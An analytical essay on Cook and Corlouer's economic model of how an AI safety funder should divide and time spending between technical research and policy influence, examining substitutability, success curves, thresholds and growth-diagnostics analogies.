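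The probability of success shows the same thing. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case, AGI would have a 10 per cent chance of going well if it arrived in 2022, and l is 0.10. (The parameter guide gives 0.15 as the best guess for l, but the notes to the results give 0.10.) Present preparedness is then about 16.7, and a 50 per cent chance requires about 38.7. If all influence vanished, the probability would fall to 3.3 per cent. If all research vanished too, it would still be 2 per cent, because a logistic curve never reaches zero. With no influence, it would take 212 units of research, eight times the 2022 stock, to raise the probability to 50 per cent.

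Anyone who reads "cannot be solved" strictly should therefore have chosen a ρ of zero or less. The words "in practise" allow another reading, in which research could do the job alone but nobody can afford enough of it. The cost equations support this second reading. At a billion dollars a year, research would take about fifty years to reach 212 units, and the funder in the model starts with four billion dollars. Cook's parameters therefore make influence practically necessary because research is so expensive. If research became much cheaper, the same ρ would imply that the field could largely do without influence.

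### Four runs with different values of ρ

Cook and Corlouer ran the model with four values of ρ. When research and influence are very poor substitutes (ρ = −10), the funder has to spend quickly to gain influence. When they are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), nearly all spending goes to research. In the standard case (ρ = 0.3), research and influence each get roughly half.

The starting stocks explain most of this. The table shows what each run implies for a field with 26 units of research and 7.5 of influence when γ is 0.6.

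| ρ | σ | Preparedness | Output elasticity of influence | Research per unit of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 18.6 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 15.8 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| −10 | 0.09 | 8.2 | above 0.99 | over 500,000 |

At ρ = −10, more research adds almost nothing to preparedness, which is 8.2 now and would stay there even if research grew a thousandfold. Only more influence can raise it, and influence gets more expensive every year, so the funder buys it early.

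At ρ = 1, a unit of influence is worth two-thirds of a unit of research, however scarce influence is. Research also costs less, because it lasts longer and spending on it runs into diminishing returns more slowly. A little money still goes to influence, because with η below 1 the first few dollars spent on either stock always earn a very high return.

Cook and Corlouer attribute the ρ = −10 result to already having much more "importance-adjusted" research than influence, which they say follows from their choice of γ. But γ hardly matters at that value of ρ. Changing it from 0.6 to 0.5 would lower preparedness only from 8.2 to 8.0. The result comes from the raw counts, 26 units of research and 7.5 of influence, much as it would with a Leontief function. With that function, a field with 6 units of research and 7 of influence is short of research, even though weighting the counts by γ (3.6 against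 2.8) would suggest that it is short of influence.

The raw counts in turn depend on the unit of money. Because research and influence have different exponents, counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies the research stock by 63 and the influence stock by about 52. The change of unit alone raises the ratio of research to influence from 3.5 to 4.2.

The four runs also differ in more than substitutability. The user enters the present probability of success and the notebook derives S₀ from it, so this probability is 10 per cent in every run. But without an explicit benchmark, the present importance of influence still changes with ρ, from 0.16 to nearly 1 down the table. A funder who is sure that 1 per cent more influence would now raise preparedness by 0.3 per cent can't use the ρ = −10 run as published, because it contradicts that belief from the start.

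### What the S-curve adds

The logistic step does not change σ, because two mixes of research and influence that give the same preparedness also give the same probability of success. The rate at which one input replaces the other therefore stays the same, and so does which input is binding. The step does change how progress on one input affects the case for spending on the other.

In the CES function, more research raises the marginal product of influence at every finite σ. In the probability of success it may raise or lower it. Differentiating Q with respect to R and then I gives

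∂²Q/∂R∂I = l · Q(1−Q) · MP_R · MP_I · [(1−ρ)/S − l(2Q−1)]

Everything in front of the bracket is positive. More research therefore makes influence more valuable only while

(1−ρ)/S > l(2Q−1)

The left side comes from the CES function and is larger when the inputs are poor substitutes. The right side comes from the curve. If success is less likely than not, 2Q−1 is negative and the condition holds for every ρ, including ρ = 1.

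In that extreme case, research and influence are perfect substitutes. With l = 0.10 and a 10 per cent chance of success, one more unit of influence adds 0.36 percentage points to that chance. If the field first gains ten units of research, the chance of success rises to 16.8 per cent and a unit of influence adds 0.56 points, because the curve is steeper there. Starting from a 90 per cent chance, the same ten units of research would cut the value of a unit of influence from 0.36 points to 0.22, because the curve flattens near the top.

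With Cook and Corlouer's ρ of 0.3 and their medium difficulty, the switch comes when success is about 58 per cent likely. If the curve stayed in the same place, the switch would come at 71 per cent with ρ = −1 and at 99.9 per cent with ρ = −10. At the 2022 stocks, with ρ = 0.3, the curve contributes about twice as much to the bracket as the CES function does. So pessimists have a reason to want more of both inputs together that has little to do with σ. People who think success is already likely have reason to believe that research and influence reduce the same remaining risk, so that more of one makes the other less valuable, unless they also think the two are very poor substitutes.

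The curve also makes the size of the endowment matter. With a tenth of the money, the discounted probability of success falls from 0.32 to 0.09, and with ten times the money it rises to 0.67. A rich funder spends faster to reach the steep middle of the curve, while a poor one saves until it can afford to get there.

### How fast the funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. In the easy case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25 per cent chance of going well, and l is 0.20. In the hard case, the figures are 4 per cent and 0.05. Raising the chance to 50 per cent takes 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

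Each cell in the table below gives the approximate share of capital to spend per year between 2022 and 2030. The figure in brackets is how much better the optimal schedule does than spending 2 per cent a year on research and 2 per cent on influence forever.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
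| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.9%) | 5% (1.6%) |

The rates for the hard case are the least reliable, because the text gives the 2050 rate as 5 per cent in one place and 6.5 per cent in another. All nine rates are well above the 1 to 3 per cent that funders were spending. Research and influence each get about half of the spending in every cell, though spending on influence drops faster after 2030 because competition raises its price.

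Substitutability also affects which AGI arrival dates the funder bets on. In one case, with a 2050 median, medium difficulty and a ρ close to zero, the funder spends heavily at once, even though influence bought in 2022 would have almost entirely decayed by 2050. When influence is essential and will soon be unaffordable, worlds in which AGI arrives late are close to hopeless, so the funder concentrates on those in which it arrives early. In another case, with a 2030 median, a ρ of 0.8 and very poor present chances of success, the funder saves for worlds in which AGI arrives late, because research can still be bought then and can largely replace influence.

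In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the parameters at random from ranges he found plausible. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent after that. He cautions that the simulation used few samples. The simulation supports the claim that funders were spending too slowly, but it is a weaker test of the balance between research and influence, because Cook assumed an even split between the two for the constant rates and didn't vary past spending, which the model uses to derive its starting stocks.

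In December 2022, Cook extended the model to measure how much a funder would gain from knowing the date, comparing a median of 2027 with one of 2039. At medium difficulty, a funder who was wrongly certain of 2039 and then switched to the best plan for 2027 would raise the discounted probability of success by 20 per cent, from 0.178 to 0.213. A funder who made the opposite mistake would gain 35 per cent by switching to the plan for 2039. (Cook's summary gives 40 and 20 per cent, with the directions reversed.) Shifting credence between the two dates by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, so a funder's beliefs about timing would have to change a lot before the budget changed.

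### Limitations and Trammell's criticism

Cook and Corlouer consider the model's most serious limitation to be that it includes only research the funder pays for, and none from universities or AI companies. If outsiders do a lot of safety research, the starting research stock of 26 is too low and influence is even scarcer by comparison, but the funder's own research spending also matters less. The model also ignores policy that delays AI and treats AI progress as separate from progress in safety research. Because a larger budget always adds to a stock, the funder in the model can never run out of worthwhile projects or do harm by spending too much.

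Phil Trammell, an economist whose work on patient philanthropy Cook and Corlouer cite, wrote several pages of comments. He thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget and whose choices don't affect what others do. Otherwise each funder has to anticipate the rest, which makes the problem a game that quickly becomes intractable as one adds detail. He left open whether assuming one big funder was close enough to the truth. But he judged that the model contained mistakes large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable.

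Cook expected research money to achieve less after the fire alarm than before it, so he lowered the exponent η from 0.3 to 0.05. But whether this lowers the return depends on the unit of currency. For a budget of $100 million, counted in millions, the return falls as intended, from 100^0.3 = 4.0 to 100^0.05 = 1.3. When the same budget is counted in billions, the return rises from 0.1^0.3 = 0.50 to 0.1^0.05 = 0.89.

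Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that he had counted in millions with a starting capital in the thousands, so he didn't think the reversal arose. He planned to keep one exponent in a future version and multiply the result by a constant. In a later comment, he called the original method "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed results with a corrected one.

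The reply addresses the reversal but not the wider dependence on units. The steepness l is a rate per unit of preparedness, and counting money in dollars instead of millions would raise present preparedness from about 17 to about 990. The 22 extra units needed for even odds would then increase preparedness by 2 per cent instead of more than doubling it. A user who keeps to millions avoids this problem, but must still work out how large a unit is to judge whether 0.10 is a sensible steepness.

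Cook called Trammell's point about the single-funder assumption fair. The project had begun with the risk of AI causing suffering on a vast scale, a small field with more or less one large funder, and he agreed that the assumption fits existential risk less well. His intuition was that it works well enough, because the funders share a goal and because AI companies probably don't cut their own safety work in response to philanthropic funding. If they did, a dollar of philanthropic research would add less to the stock of research than the growth equation implies.

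### The 2022 inputs four years later

The funder's starting capital of $4 billion is now out of date. Cook thought donors had committed $32.3 billion to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's funding, and assumed they had set aside roughly 15 per cent of it for reducing risks from AGI, which gives at least $4 billion. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model appeared. In the model, halving the starting capital lowers the discounted probability of success from 0.32 to 0.22.

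Forecasters now expect AGI sooner. In October 2022, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, which matched the middle column of the spending table. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system, about six years away. The closest match is now the left-hand column, with spending of 25 to 35 per cent a year. That column is for a median of 2030, which was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote, and its rates are based on the capital and stocks of 2022.

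The stocks of research and influence have also changed since October 2022. At Cook's rates of decay, 89 per cent of the research that existed then would still be useful today, but only 37 per cent of the influence. Without new spending on either, the ratio of research to influence would have risen from 3.5 to about 8.4. Funders, companies and governments have added to both since then, but the model doesn't include those additions.

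## Where research and influence stop substituting for each other

Cook picked ρ = 0.3 from a general impression of the problem. An alternative is to describe step by step how a safety measure comes into use, then derive the production function from that description. Processes that look similar can give quite different elasticities of substitution, and one of them reverses the usual advice to work on the weaker input.

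### One measure at a time, or several at once

Suppose a small government team designs a test for one dangerous skill in AI models, persuades companies to run it, and only then starts on the next test. The team could design 12 tests a year if it did nothing else, or get 3 a year adopted if the tests already existed. Each test takes one month to design and four months to get adopted, so the team completes one every five months, or 2.4 a year.

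In general, if the team could research R measures a year or get I measures adopted, each measure takes 1/R + 1/I years from start to finish. The number completed per year is

RI/(R + I)

This is half the harmonic mean of R and I, which is the CES function with ρ = −1 and equal weights. Halving the output doesn't affect how the inputs substitute for each other, so σ is 0.5. The output elasticity of each input is its stage's share of the total time. Adoption takes four of the five months, so one per cent more influence raises the rate by about 0.8 per cent. Doubling influence would raise the rate from 2.4 to 4 tests a year, while doubling research would raise it only to 2.7, and no amount of research could raise it above 3.

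Deriving the function this way also solves the problem with units. If each measure takes a units of research effort and b units of adoption effort, the rate is 1/(a/R + b/I), where R and I are now the effort available per year. Counting research effort in person-months instead of person-years multiplies both a and R by 12, so the rate stays the same. The weights a and b come from the workload, so the modeller doesn't have to guess them, and σ is 0.5 whatever they are.

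Computer scientists call this limit on speeding up one stage Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to AI agents that help design computer hardware. If generating a candidate design takes 20 per cent of the total time, making that stage 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, and even an instant generator would make it only 1.25 times as fast. The 20 per cent is illustrative, not measured, and the paper notes that real workflows are not serial.

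If the government team had different people for research and persuasion, its researchers would be idle for four months out of every five unless they started on the next test, which they probably would. An AI company might work this way, with safety researchers who keep producing ways to monitor AI agents while a separate group negotiates with product managers to get the earlier ones into use. When both stages run at the same time on different measures, the slower stage limits yearly output to min(R, I). This is the Leontief function, with σ = 0. At the same speeds as before, the company adopts 3 measures a year and its backlog grows by 9 a year.

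Running both stages at once therefore raises output from 2.4 to 3 measures a year but makes research and influence worse substitutes. Before the change, faster research saved the government team a little time on every test, whereas in the company it only lengthens the queue.

Some work has to be done in sequence. For instance, researchers may need to see how one monitoring method performs in real use before they can design its successor. Even in the company, any single measure takes at least five months from start to finish. If AGI were six months away and one measure mattered most, that measure would take 1/R + 1/I years to complete, so faster research would help.

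The Leontief result also assumes that all measures are equally valuable. If they aren't, negotiators with a backlog can pick the best. Suppose the values of new measures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the company adopts the best three each year. With 12 to choose from, the best three have an average value of about 0.85, and with 24 the average is 0.92. Doubling research therefore raises the total value of adopted measures by 9 per cent, even though the company still adopts only three. Doubling influence would raise it by 73 per cent. Influence is still much the tighter constraint, but extra research now has some value.

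Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses the same family of functions to model research itself. He writes the rate of progress as a generalised mean of the output of many research tasks, with an exponent that represents the strength of bottlenecks. Jones allows only negative exponents, so he assumes that bottlenecks exist and can use the model only to study how much they slow research. For the government team and the company, the negative exponent follows from the order of the work.

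### When success takes both, and when either is enough

Preparedness may depend less on a yearly rate than on whether certain things happen at all. Suppose AGI will go well only if researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems and a law makes companies use it. Let p be the probability that the research succeeds and q the probability that the law passes. If the two are independent, the probability of success is

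P = pq

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with both exponents equal to 1. The exponents sum to 2, so increasing both inputs by 1 per cent raises P by about 2 per cent. However, the isoquants are the same as those of the equal-weight version, and σ is 1.

Now suppose that either achievement would be enough. Researchers might learn to build safe AI that is as cheap and capable as any other kind, which would leave companies little reason to build the unsafe kind. Or governments might manage to keep anyone from using unsafe AI. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, a page on a website for explanatory articles, argues that each of these would deal with the main danger without the other. Success then fails to come only if both routes fail, so

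P = 1 − (1−p)(1−q)

The table starts from p = 0.8 for research and q = 0.2 for influence.

| | Both necessary | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Add 0.1 to influence | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Add 0.1 to research | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Make influence certain | 0.80 | 1 |
| Make research certain | 0.20 | 1 |

If research has a 0.8 chance of succeeding and influence has a 0.2 chance, the better one to improve depends on whether success requires both. When both are necessary, better influence helps only if research succeeds, so adding 0.1 to influence's chance raises the overall chance of success by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Adding 0.1 to research's chance raises it by only 0.02, so improving influence, the weaker input, does more. When either is sufficient, better influence helps only if research fails, and the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The same improvement to research, the stronger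 input, then adds 0.08.

Engineers have long used this result to decide which part of a machine to improve. Rausand's *Component Importance* derives it from a measure that Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed in 1969, the change in a system's reliability per unit change in the reliability of one component. A given improvement helps most when made to the weakest component of a series system, which works only if every component works, or to the strongest component of a parallel system, which works if any component does. Vatn's lecture notes, *TPK4120* (2021), compare the series case to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link.

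As with CES functions, the advice depends on the size and kind of step. Raising either probability by one per cent of its current value has the same effect on pq. If success requires both inputs, making influence certain helps more than making research certain, but if either is enough, the gains are equal. Rausand calls the gain from making a component certain its improvement potential and notes that it is equal for all components of a parallel system. Equal steps in probability are also unlikely to be equally difficult, since getting research from 0.8 to 0.9 could take far more work than getting influence from 0.2 to 0.3.

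The either-sufficient formula lies outside the CES family with ρ at or below 1. As influence gets scarcer along an isoquant, it becomes less valuable relative to research, the reverse of the usual pattern, because research is then more likely to succeed and the law is less likely to be needed. The elasticity of substitution is therefore negative, about −2.1 at the starting point, and concentrating on one route works better than splitting effort between them. The effect is weak when both routes are unlikely to succeed. With two chances of 0.05, P is 0.0975, close to their sum of 0.1, and research and influence are nearly perfect substitutes.

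A funder may not know whether success requires both research and influence or only one of them. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that either would be enough, adding 0.1 to influence raises the probability of success by 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.056, while adding 0.1 to research raises it by 0.044. The two gains are equal at a 50 per cent chance, whatever the values of p and q. So when p and q differ and the steps in probability are equal, adding to the stronger input is better only if she thinks it more likely than not that either would be enough.

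All of this assumes independence, and Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure is unusable when components fail from a common cause. Legislators might, for example, refuse to require a method of detecting deception until somebody has found one. If the law can pass only when the research has succeeded, and its overall chance of passing, q, is still 0.2, the probability of getting both is 0.2 instead of 0.16. Raising the research's chance of success, p, to 0.9 then adds nothing, while raising q to 0.3 adds the full 0.1. Dependence alone has changed the probability of getting both from a Cobb-Douglas function to a Leontief one, min(p, q).

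Research can also look more self-sufficient than it is when safety techniques fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques, each of which fails a tenth of the time and would be enough by itself if it worked. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together a tenth of the time, as often as one technique alone. One failure they expect many techniques to share is that developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety. If companies have only a 0.2 chance of accepting that cost, and every technique depends on it, no number of techniques can raise the chance of success above 0.2.

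### Minimum requirements

In practice, a small amount of influence may achieve nothing, even when research is not the bottleneck. The analysis so far has assumed otherwise. For instance, if outside testers can't get access to a model before its release, having three friends at the company instead of one hardly matters. Research may also have to reach a minimum before it helps, such as enough understanding to tell a safe model from one that only behaves well in tests.

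One can add such minimums to the Cobb-Douglas function by subtracting a threshold from each input:

S = (R − R_min)^γ · (I − I_min)^(1−γ)

Preparedness is zero if either stock is at or below its threshold. Economists call this the Stone-Geary form. Stone and Geary used it to model households that need a minimum amount of some goods to survive.

In *A Note on Threshold Factor Level(s) and Stone-Geary Technology*, Beattie and Aradhyula (2015) proposed the Stone-Geary form as a production function and fitted it to field trials of cotton in California and wheat in Arizona. They found that crops in the desert needed roughly 15 inches of water before they yielded anything. The estimated threshold for nitrogen fertiliser was negative, though not statistically significant, which makes sense because soil already supplies some nitrogen. The trials covered only two crops at two sites, and nobody has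 run comparable trials on AI policy, but the results show that two inputs to one process can have thresholds of opposite sign.

Take again the field with 100 units of research and 10 of influence, give the inputs equal weights, and set the thresholds at 20 and 8. These numbers are hypothetical. Only 80 units of research and 2 of influence are above the thresholds, and preparedness is the square root of 160, or 12.6. The output elasticity of influence is its weight times I/(I − I_min), so the two elasticities are

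influence: 0.5 × 10/2 = 2.5

research: 0.5 × 100/80 = 0.625

Without thresholds, both elasticities would be 0.5. One per cent more influence is a tenth of a unit, but it adds 5 per cent to the two usable units, so it has four times the effect of one per cent more research. The elasticities add up to more than one because growth in both stocks also moves the field further above its minimums.

The thresholds also make losses of influence much harder to offset. If influence falls from 10 to 9, research has to rise from 100 to 180 to keep preparedness the same, compared with only 111 under Cobb-Douglas without thresholds. If influence falls to 8.5, research has to rise to 340, and at 8 no amount of research is enough. The elasticity of substitution at the starting point is 0.5, compared with 1 without thresholds. It rises towards 1 as both stocks move far above their minimums.

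The value of more influence depends heavily on where its threshold lies. If the threshold were 5 instead of 8, the output elasticity of influence would be 1, and if it were 9, the elasticity would be 5. A field close to its minimum can therefore have a good idea of its stocks and still badly misjudge the value of more influence because it has the threshold wrong.

The thresholds are hard to detect when both inputs are well above them. Suppose the field had 100 units each of research and influence, and an analyst unaware of any minimum fitted a plain Cobb-Douglas function to the effects of small changes. The table compares her predictions with the actual results as influence falls and research stays at 100. Preparedness is shown as a percentage of its starting value.

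| Influence | Fitted Cobb-Douglas | Actual, with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 97 | 97 |
| 50 | 69 | 68 |
| 10 | 29 | 15 |
| 8 | 25 | 0 |

A constant elasticity of substitution may describe modest changes to today's mix of research and influence well but fail when either one grows or shrinks many times over. Losing half the influence would give no strong reason to doubt a constant-elasticity function, and no hint of the collapse that larger losses would cause.

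*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a related caution about AI systems that speed up AI research. The elasticities in its baseline model may fall over time as human labour, computing power or data runs short, depending on how complementary these inputs are.

Arbital gives a reason to expect the same for research and influence. It measures technical progress by how far safe AI lags behind unsafe AI in efficiency. It judges that society has a good chance of coping with a 10 per cent gap, since informal cooperation among researchers and light regulation might cover it. Society is unlikely to cope with a tenfold gap, because whoever used unsafe AI could increase their share of the world's resources by a factor of 30 to 1,000 in a decade. A modest amount of extra coordination can therefore offset a modest weakness in research, but offsetting a severe one takes controls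 strict enough to catch even a very small number of defectors. The figures are rough, but the argument explains why the rate of exchange could worsen faster than any constant σ would allow.

### Perfect techniques without adoption, and authority without techniques

Extreme cases test whether an input is essential. If researchers found perfect techniques but nobody adopted them, the world would be no better prepared than it would be without them. Influence therefore seems essential, which in the CES family would mean that σ is 1 or less.

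But the example assumes that nobody adopts the techniques, so it shows only that adoption is essential. Adoption is an outcome, and whether it requires influence, which is an input, depends on the technique. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is meant to make models less harmful. Dung and Mai point out that it also makes an erratic raw model much easier to use, at moderate cost, and that many developers now apply it by default. A company has a commercial reason to use such a technique even if no safety advocate has ever spoken to it. If all the perfect techniques were like this, a field with no influence could still succeed.

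Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that AI systems which each behave as intended can still do serious harm together, through competition and through their effects on institutions, so technical work should complement political measures and not replace them. He disagrees with Arbital partly about what counts as success. Arbital is mainly concerned with AI that takes resources out of its users' control, which a cheap and safe design would largely prevent. Großmann also counts harm to society from systems that their users do control. On his broader definition, influence could be essential however good and cheap the techniques are.

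In the reverse case, a regulator has full authority over every AI developer, but no one knows how to make an advanced system safe. The regulator can order companies to run tests, but none of the tests can distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. If AGI arrived under these conditions, the regulator would have nothing useful to require, which suggests that research is essential.

One objection is that the regulator can order everyone to stop developing AI, which doesn't require any technique for making AI safe. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement calling for such a halt from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards extinction from AI as a real possibility. The halt would last until somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI act as people intend.

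The objection is right that a halt can prevent catastrophe for as long as it holds, but it doesn't show that influence alone can produce preparedness. A halt delays AGI without making anyone more prepared for it, and Cook and Corlouer's definitions already exclude the power to delay forever. The Institute's condition for ending the halt is a research result, so its plan still requires research, and influence provides time to do it.

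Stopping everyone also takes an extraordinary amount of influence. According to Arbital, complete coordination would work however far safe AI lagged behind, but it becomes extremely difficult as the gap widens. The gap is widest when there are no safety techniques at all. Dung and Mai make a similar point about a proposal to limit AI systems to 2010 capabilities. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the benefits of going further are so large that many developers would probably do so anyway. It is coherent to assume enough authority to hold them back permanently, but that is far from any mix of research and influence a funder is likely to face.

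One could reasonably believe that influence is not essential, because companies will adopt some techniques without being asked, but that no amount of authority can prepare the world for AGI without research. The CES function can't represent this view because it makes either both inputs essential or neither. Giving each input its own threshold solves the problem. For example, research could have a threshold of 20 and influence a threshold of −5, which is negative by analogy with the nitrogen already in the soil. Then 100 units of research and no influence give a preparedness of 20, but with 20 or fewer units of research, preparedness is zero regardless of influence.

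## Which input should receive the next dollar

Even if one more unit of influence would add more preparedness than one more unit of research, research can still be the better purchase, because a unit of influence may cost much more. What a funder gets for a dollar is the marginal product of an input divided by the cost of a unit. If p_R and p_I are the costs of the next unit of each, the next dollar should go to influence when

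MP_I / p_I > MP_R / p_R

In the field with 100 units of research and 10 of influence, with equal weights, a unit of influence was worth 100 units of research at ρ = −1, ten under Cobb-Douglas and five at ρ = 0.3. Suppose a unit of influence costs ten times as much as a unit of research. A dollar spent on influence then achieves ten times as much as a dollar spent on research at ρ = −1, and the same amount under Cobb-Douglas. At ρ = 0.3 it achieves only half as much, even though influence is scarcer.

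Comparing inputs per dollar also avoids the problem of units. If the modeller counts influence in tenths of the old unit and adjusts the weights to match, the marginal product and price of influence both fall to a tenth, so their ratio stays the same.

### The cheapest mix

At the cheapest mix for a given level of preparedness, a dollar achieves the same on either input. If it didn't, the funder could move a dollar from one to the other and gain preparedness for free. The ratio of marginal products therefore equals the ratio of prices. Since 1−ρ is 1/σ, this means

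((1−γ)/γ) · (R/I)^(1/σ) = p_I/p_R

and solving for the mix gives

R/I = (γp_I / ((1−γ)p_R))^σ

Turning this upside down and multiplying by p_I/p_R gives the ratio of spending on influence to spending on research:

p_I·I / (p_R·R) = ((1−γ)/γ)^σ · (p_I/p_R)^(1−σ)

When influence becomes more expensive, the funder pays more for each unit but buys fewer units. The sign of the exponent 1−σ determines which effect is larger. If σ is below 1, she cuts her purchases proportionally less than the price rises, so influence takes a larger share of her spending. If σ is above 1, she switches to research so readily that influence's share falls.

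For example, suppose a funder has $100 to build both stocks from nothing, the weights are equal, and every unit costs $1. She buys 50 units of each and gets a preparedness of 50. The table shows her best plan if a unit of influence costs $10 instead.

| σ | Share spent on influence | Units of influence | Units of research | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 7.6 | 24 | 11.5 |
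| 1 | 50% | 5 | 50 | 15.8 |
| 1.43 | 27% | 2.7 | 73 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.9 | 91 | 27.5 |

She ends up with far less influence in every row. At σ = 0.5 she spends half as much again on it as before and gets less than a sixth of the original amount. A rising price is therefore a reason to spend more on influence only if research and influence are gross complements. At the σ of 1.43 that Cook and Corlouer chose, it is a reason to spend less. (A rise that has yet to happen is another matter, since it can be a reason to buy early.)

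A funder can use this result without knowing γ. If her current split minimises cost, a tenfold rise in the price of influence multiplies the best ratio of influence spending to research spending by 10^(1−σ). If she was right to spend 20 per cent on influence before the rise, she should spend 44 per cent after it at σ = 0.5, or 8.5 per cent at σ = 1.43.

These shares describe the whole stock, so a funder who inherits a lopsided field may need to spend her next dollars very differently. With influence at ten times the price of research, the cheapest mix at ρ = −1 has about 3.2 units of research per unit of influence. The field with 100 units of research and 10 of influence has ten per unit, so all new money should go to influence until it reaches about 32 units. At ρ = 0.3 the cheapest mix has about 27 units of research per unit of influence, so all new money should go to research until it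 reaches about 268 units. If spending has diminishing returns, as Cook and Corlouer assume, the price of the favoured input rises as the funder buys more of it in a year, and some money should go to the other input sooner.

### Scarce inputs and shadow prices

Development economists face a similar problem when they advise a poor country on what to reform first. The country may be short of savings, schools, roads and honest courts, and its government can't fix everything. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) recommend starting with the most binding constraint, as measured by its shadow price, which is the gain from relaxing the constraint slightly. In the model of research and influence, the shadow price of a stock is its marginal product.

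Hausmann and colleagues model an economy with many distortions, such as taxes or missing markets. Each distortion creates a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the person doing it. Reducing one distortion has a direct benefit, λ, but may also ease or worsen others. For example, cutting the tariff on steel could further expand a car industry that tariffs had already made too large. Because economists can rarely predict these side effects, Hausmann and colleagues advise choosing the reform with the largest λ, since side effects are least likely to cancel the largest direct benefit.

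They contrast this with removing the largest distortion. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik 2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. The tax may be the worst distortion in the economy, but abolishing it would achieve little because there is hardly any aircraft industry.

Looking for the smallest stock can mislead in the same way. In the 1990s Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and had some of the least-schooled workers in Latin America, so a comparison with other countries would have suggested more saving and more schools for both. But only Brazil was paying high prices for what it lacked. Its real overnight interest rate was above 30 per cent in 1998, it had borrowed abroad almost to the point of bankruptcy, and its returns to education were about the highest in the region. El Salvador had cheap credit, an investment-grade rating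 and banks that lent to firms in neighbouring countries because they couldn't find enough borrowers at home. Its returns to education were below the regional average. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings was holding back Brazil, whereas El Salvador lacked investments worth making.

Growth Lab, Hausmann's research group, describes a binding constraint as usually short in supply "and therefore high in price", but in El Salvador the supply was short and the price was not high.

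*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008), as summarised by Lippolis (2022) in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, gives four signs of a binding constraint. Its shadow price is high, changes in it produce large changes in the outcome, people try to get round it, and those who need little of the scarce thing do better than those who need a lot. Hausmann illustrates the last sign with the Sahara, in a passage quoted in the World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Among the few animals that thrive there, many are camels and very few are hippopotamuses, which suggests that water is the constraint.

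AI safety has no market in preparedness, but one could still look for these signs. If influence were the binding constraint, a safety researcher whom company leaders trust would get far more techniques into use than an equally able outsider, and a new testing law would quickly bring neglected techniques into use. Researchers would favour techniques that companies want for commercial reasons, because those need little persuasion, and these would spread while equally good ones went unused. If research were the binding constraint, a new law would change little, because companies would have no good techniques to adopt, and regulators would compete for the few people who could tell them what to require. Salaries are a poorer guide, since an AI company may pay a safety researcher well for making its products more pleasant to use.

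The shadow price leaves out the cost of relaxing the constraint, so a funder still has to divide the shadow price by that cost. There may also be more than one binding constraint. Lippolis reports an objection by the economist Francisco Rodríguez, who asked why a government should remove one constraint completely instead of halving two. Rodríguez has a point under CES with σ strictly between zero and infinity, because both inputs have a positive shadow price, and buying more of one lowers its own shadow price and raises the other's.

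The binding constraint can also change. Hausmann and colleagues describe how the Dominican Republic got around its main obstacle with modest reforms and grew fast for more than a decade, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed its weak institutions. They think growth had raised the value of improving those institutions. Likewise, if a campaign for policy influence succeeds, research could then be the better use of the next dollar.

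### When others spend less in response

So far, everyone else has gone on spending as before. Trammell's criticism of the single-funder assumption was that they may not. Suppose that for each dollar a donor gives to an input, others withdraw c dollars from it. The input then gains only 1−c dollars, and the donor should compare

(1−c_I) · MP_I/p_I with (1−c_R) · MP_R/p_R

c can be close to 1, as it was for saving in El Salvador. As Salvadorans working abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment barely changed. Hausmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that savings were not the constraint, because a country short of savings would have invested the extra money.

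In the field with 100 units of research and 10 of influence, where a unit of influence costs ten times as much as a unit of research, a difference in c can change which input is the better purchase. At ρ = 0.3, a dollar spent on research achieves twice as much as a dollar spent on influence, but research loses this lead if c_R is above 0.5 and c_I is zero. At ρ = −1, a dollar spent on influence achieves ten times as much as one spent on research, and if c_R is zero, research becomes the better purchase only when c_I is above 0.9. Under Cobb-Douglas, the two are equal before accounting for c, so the input with the lower c is the better purchase.

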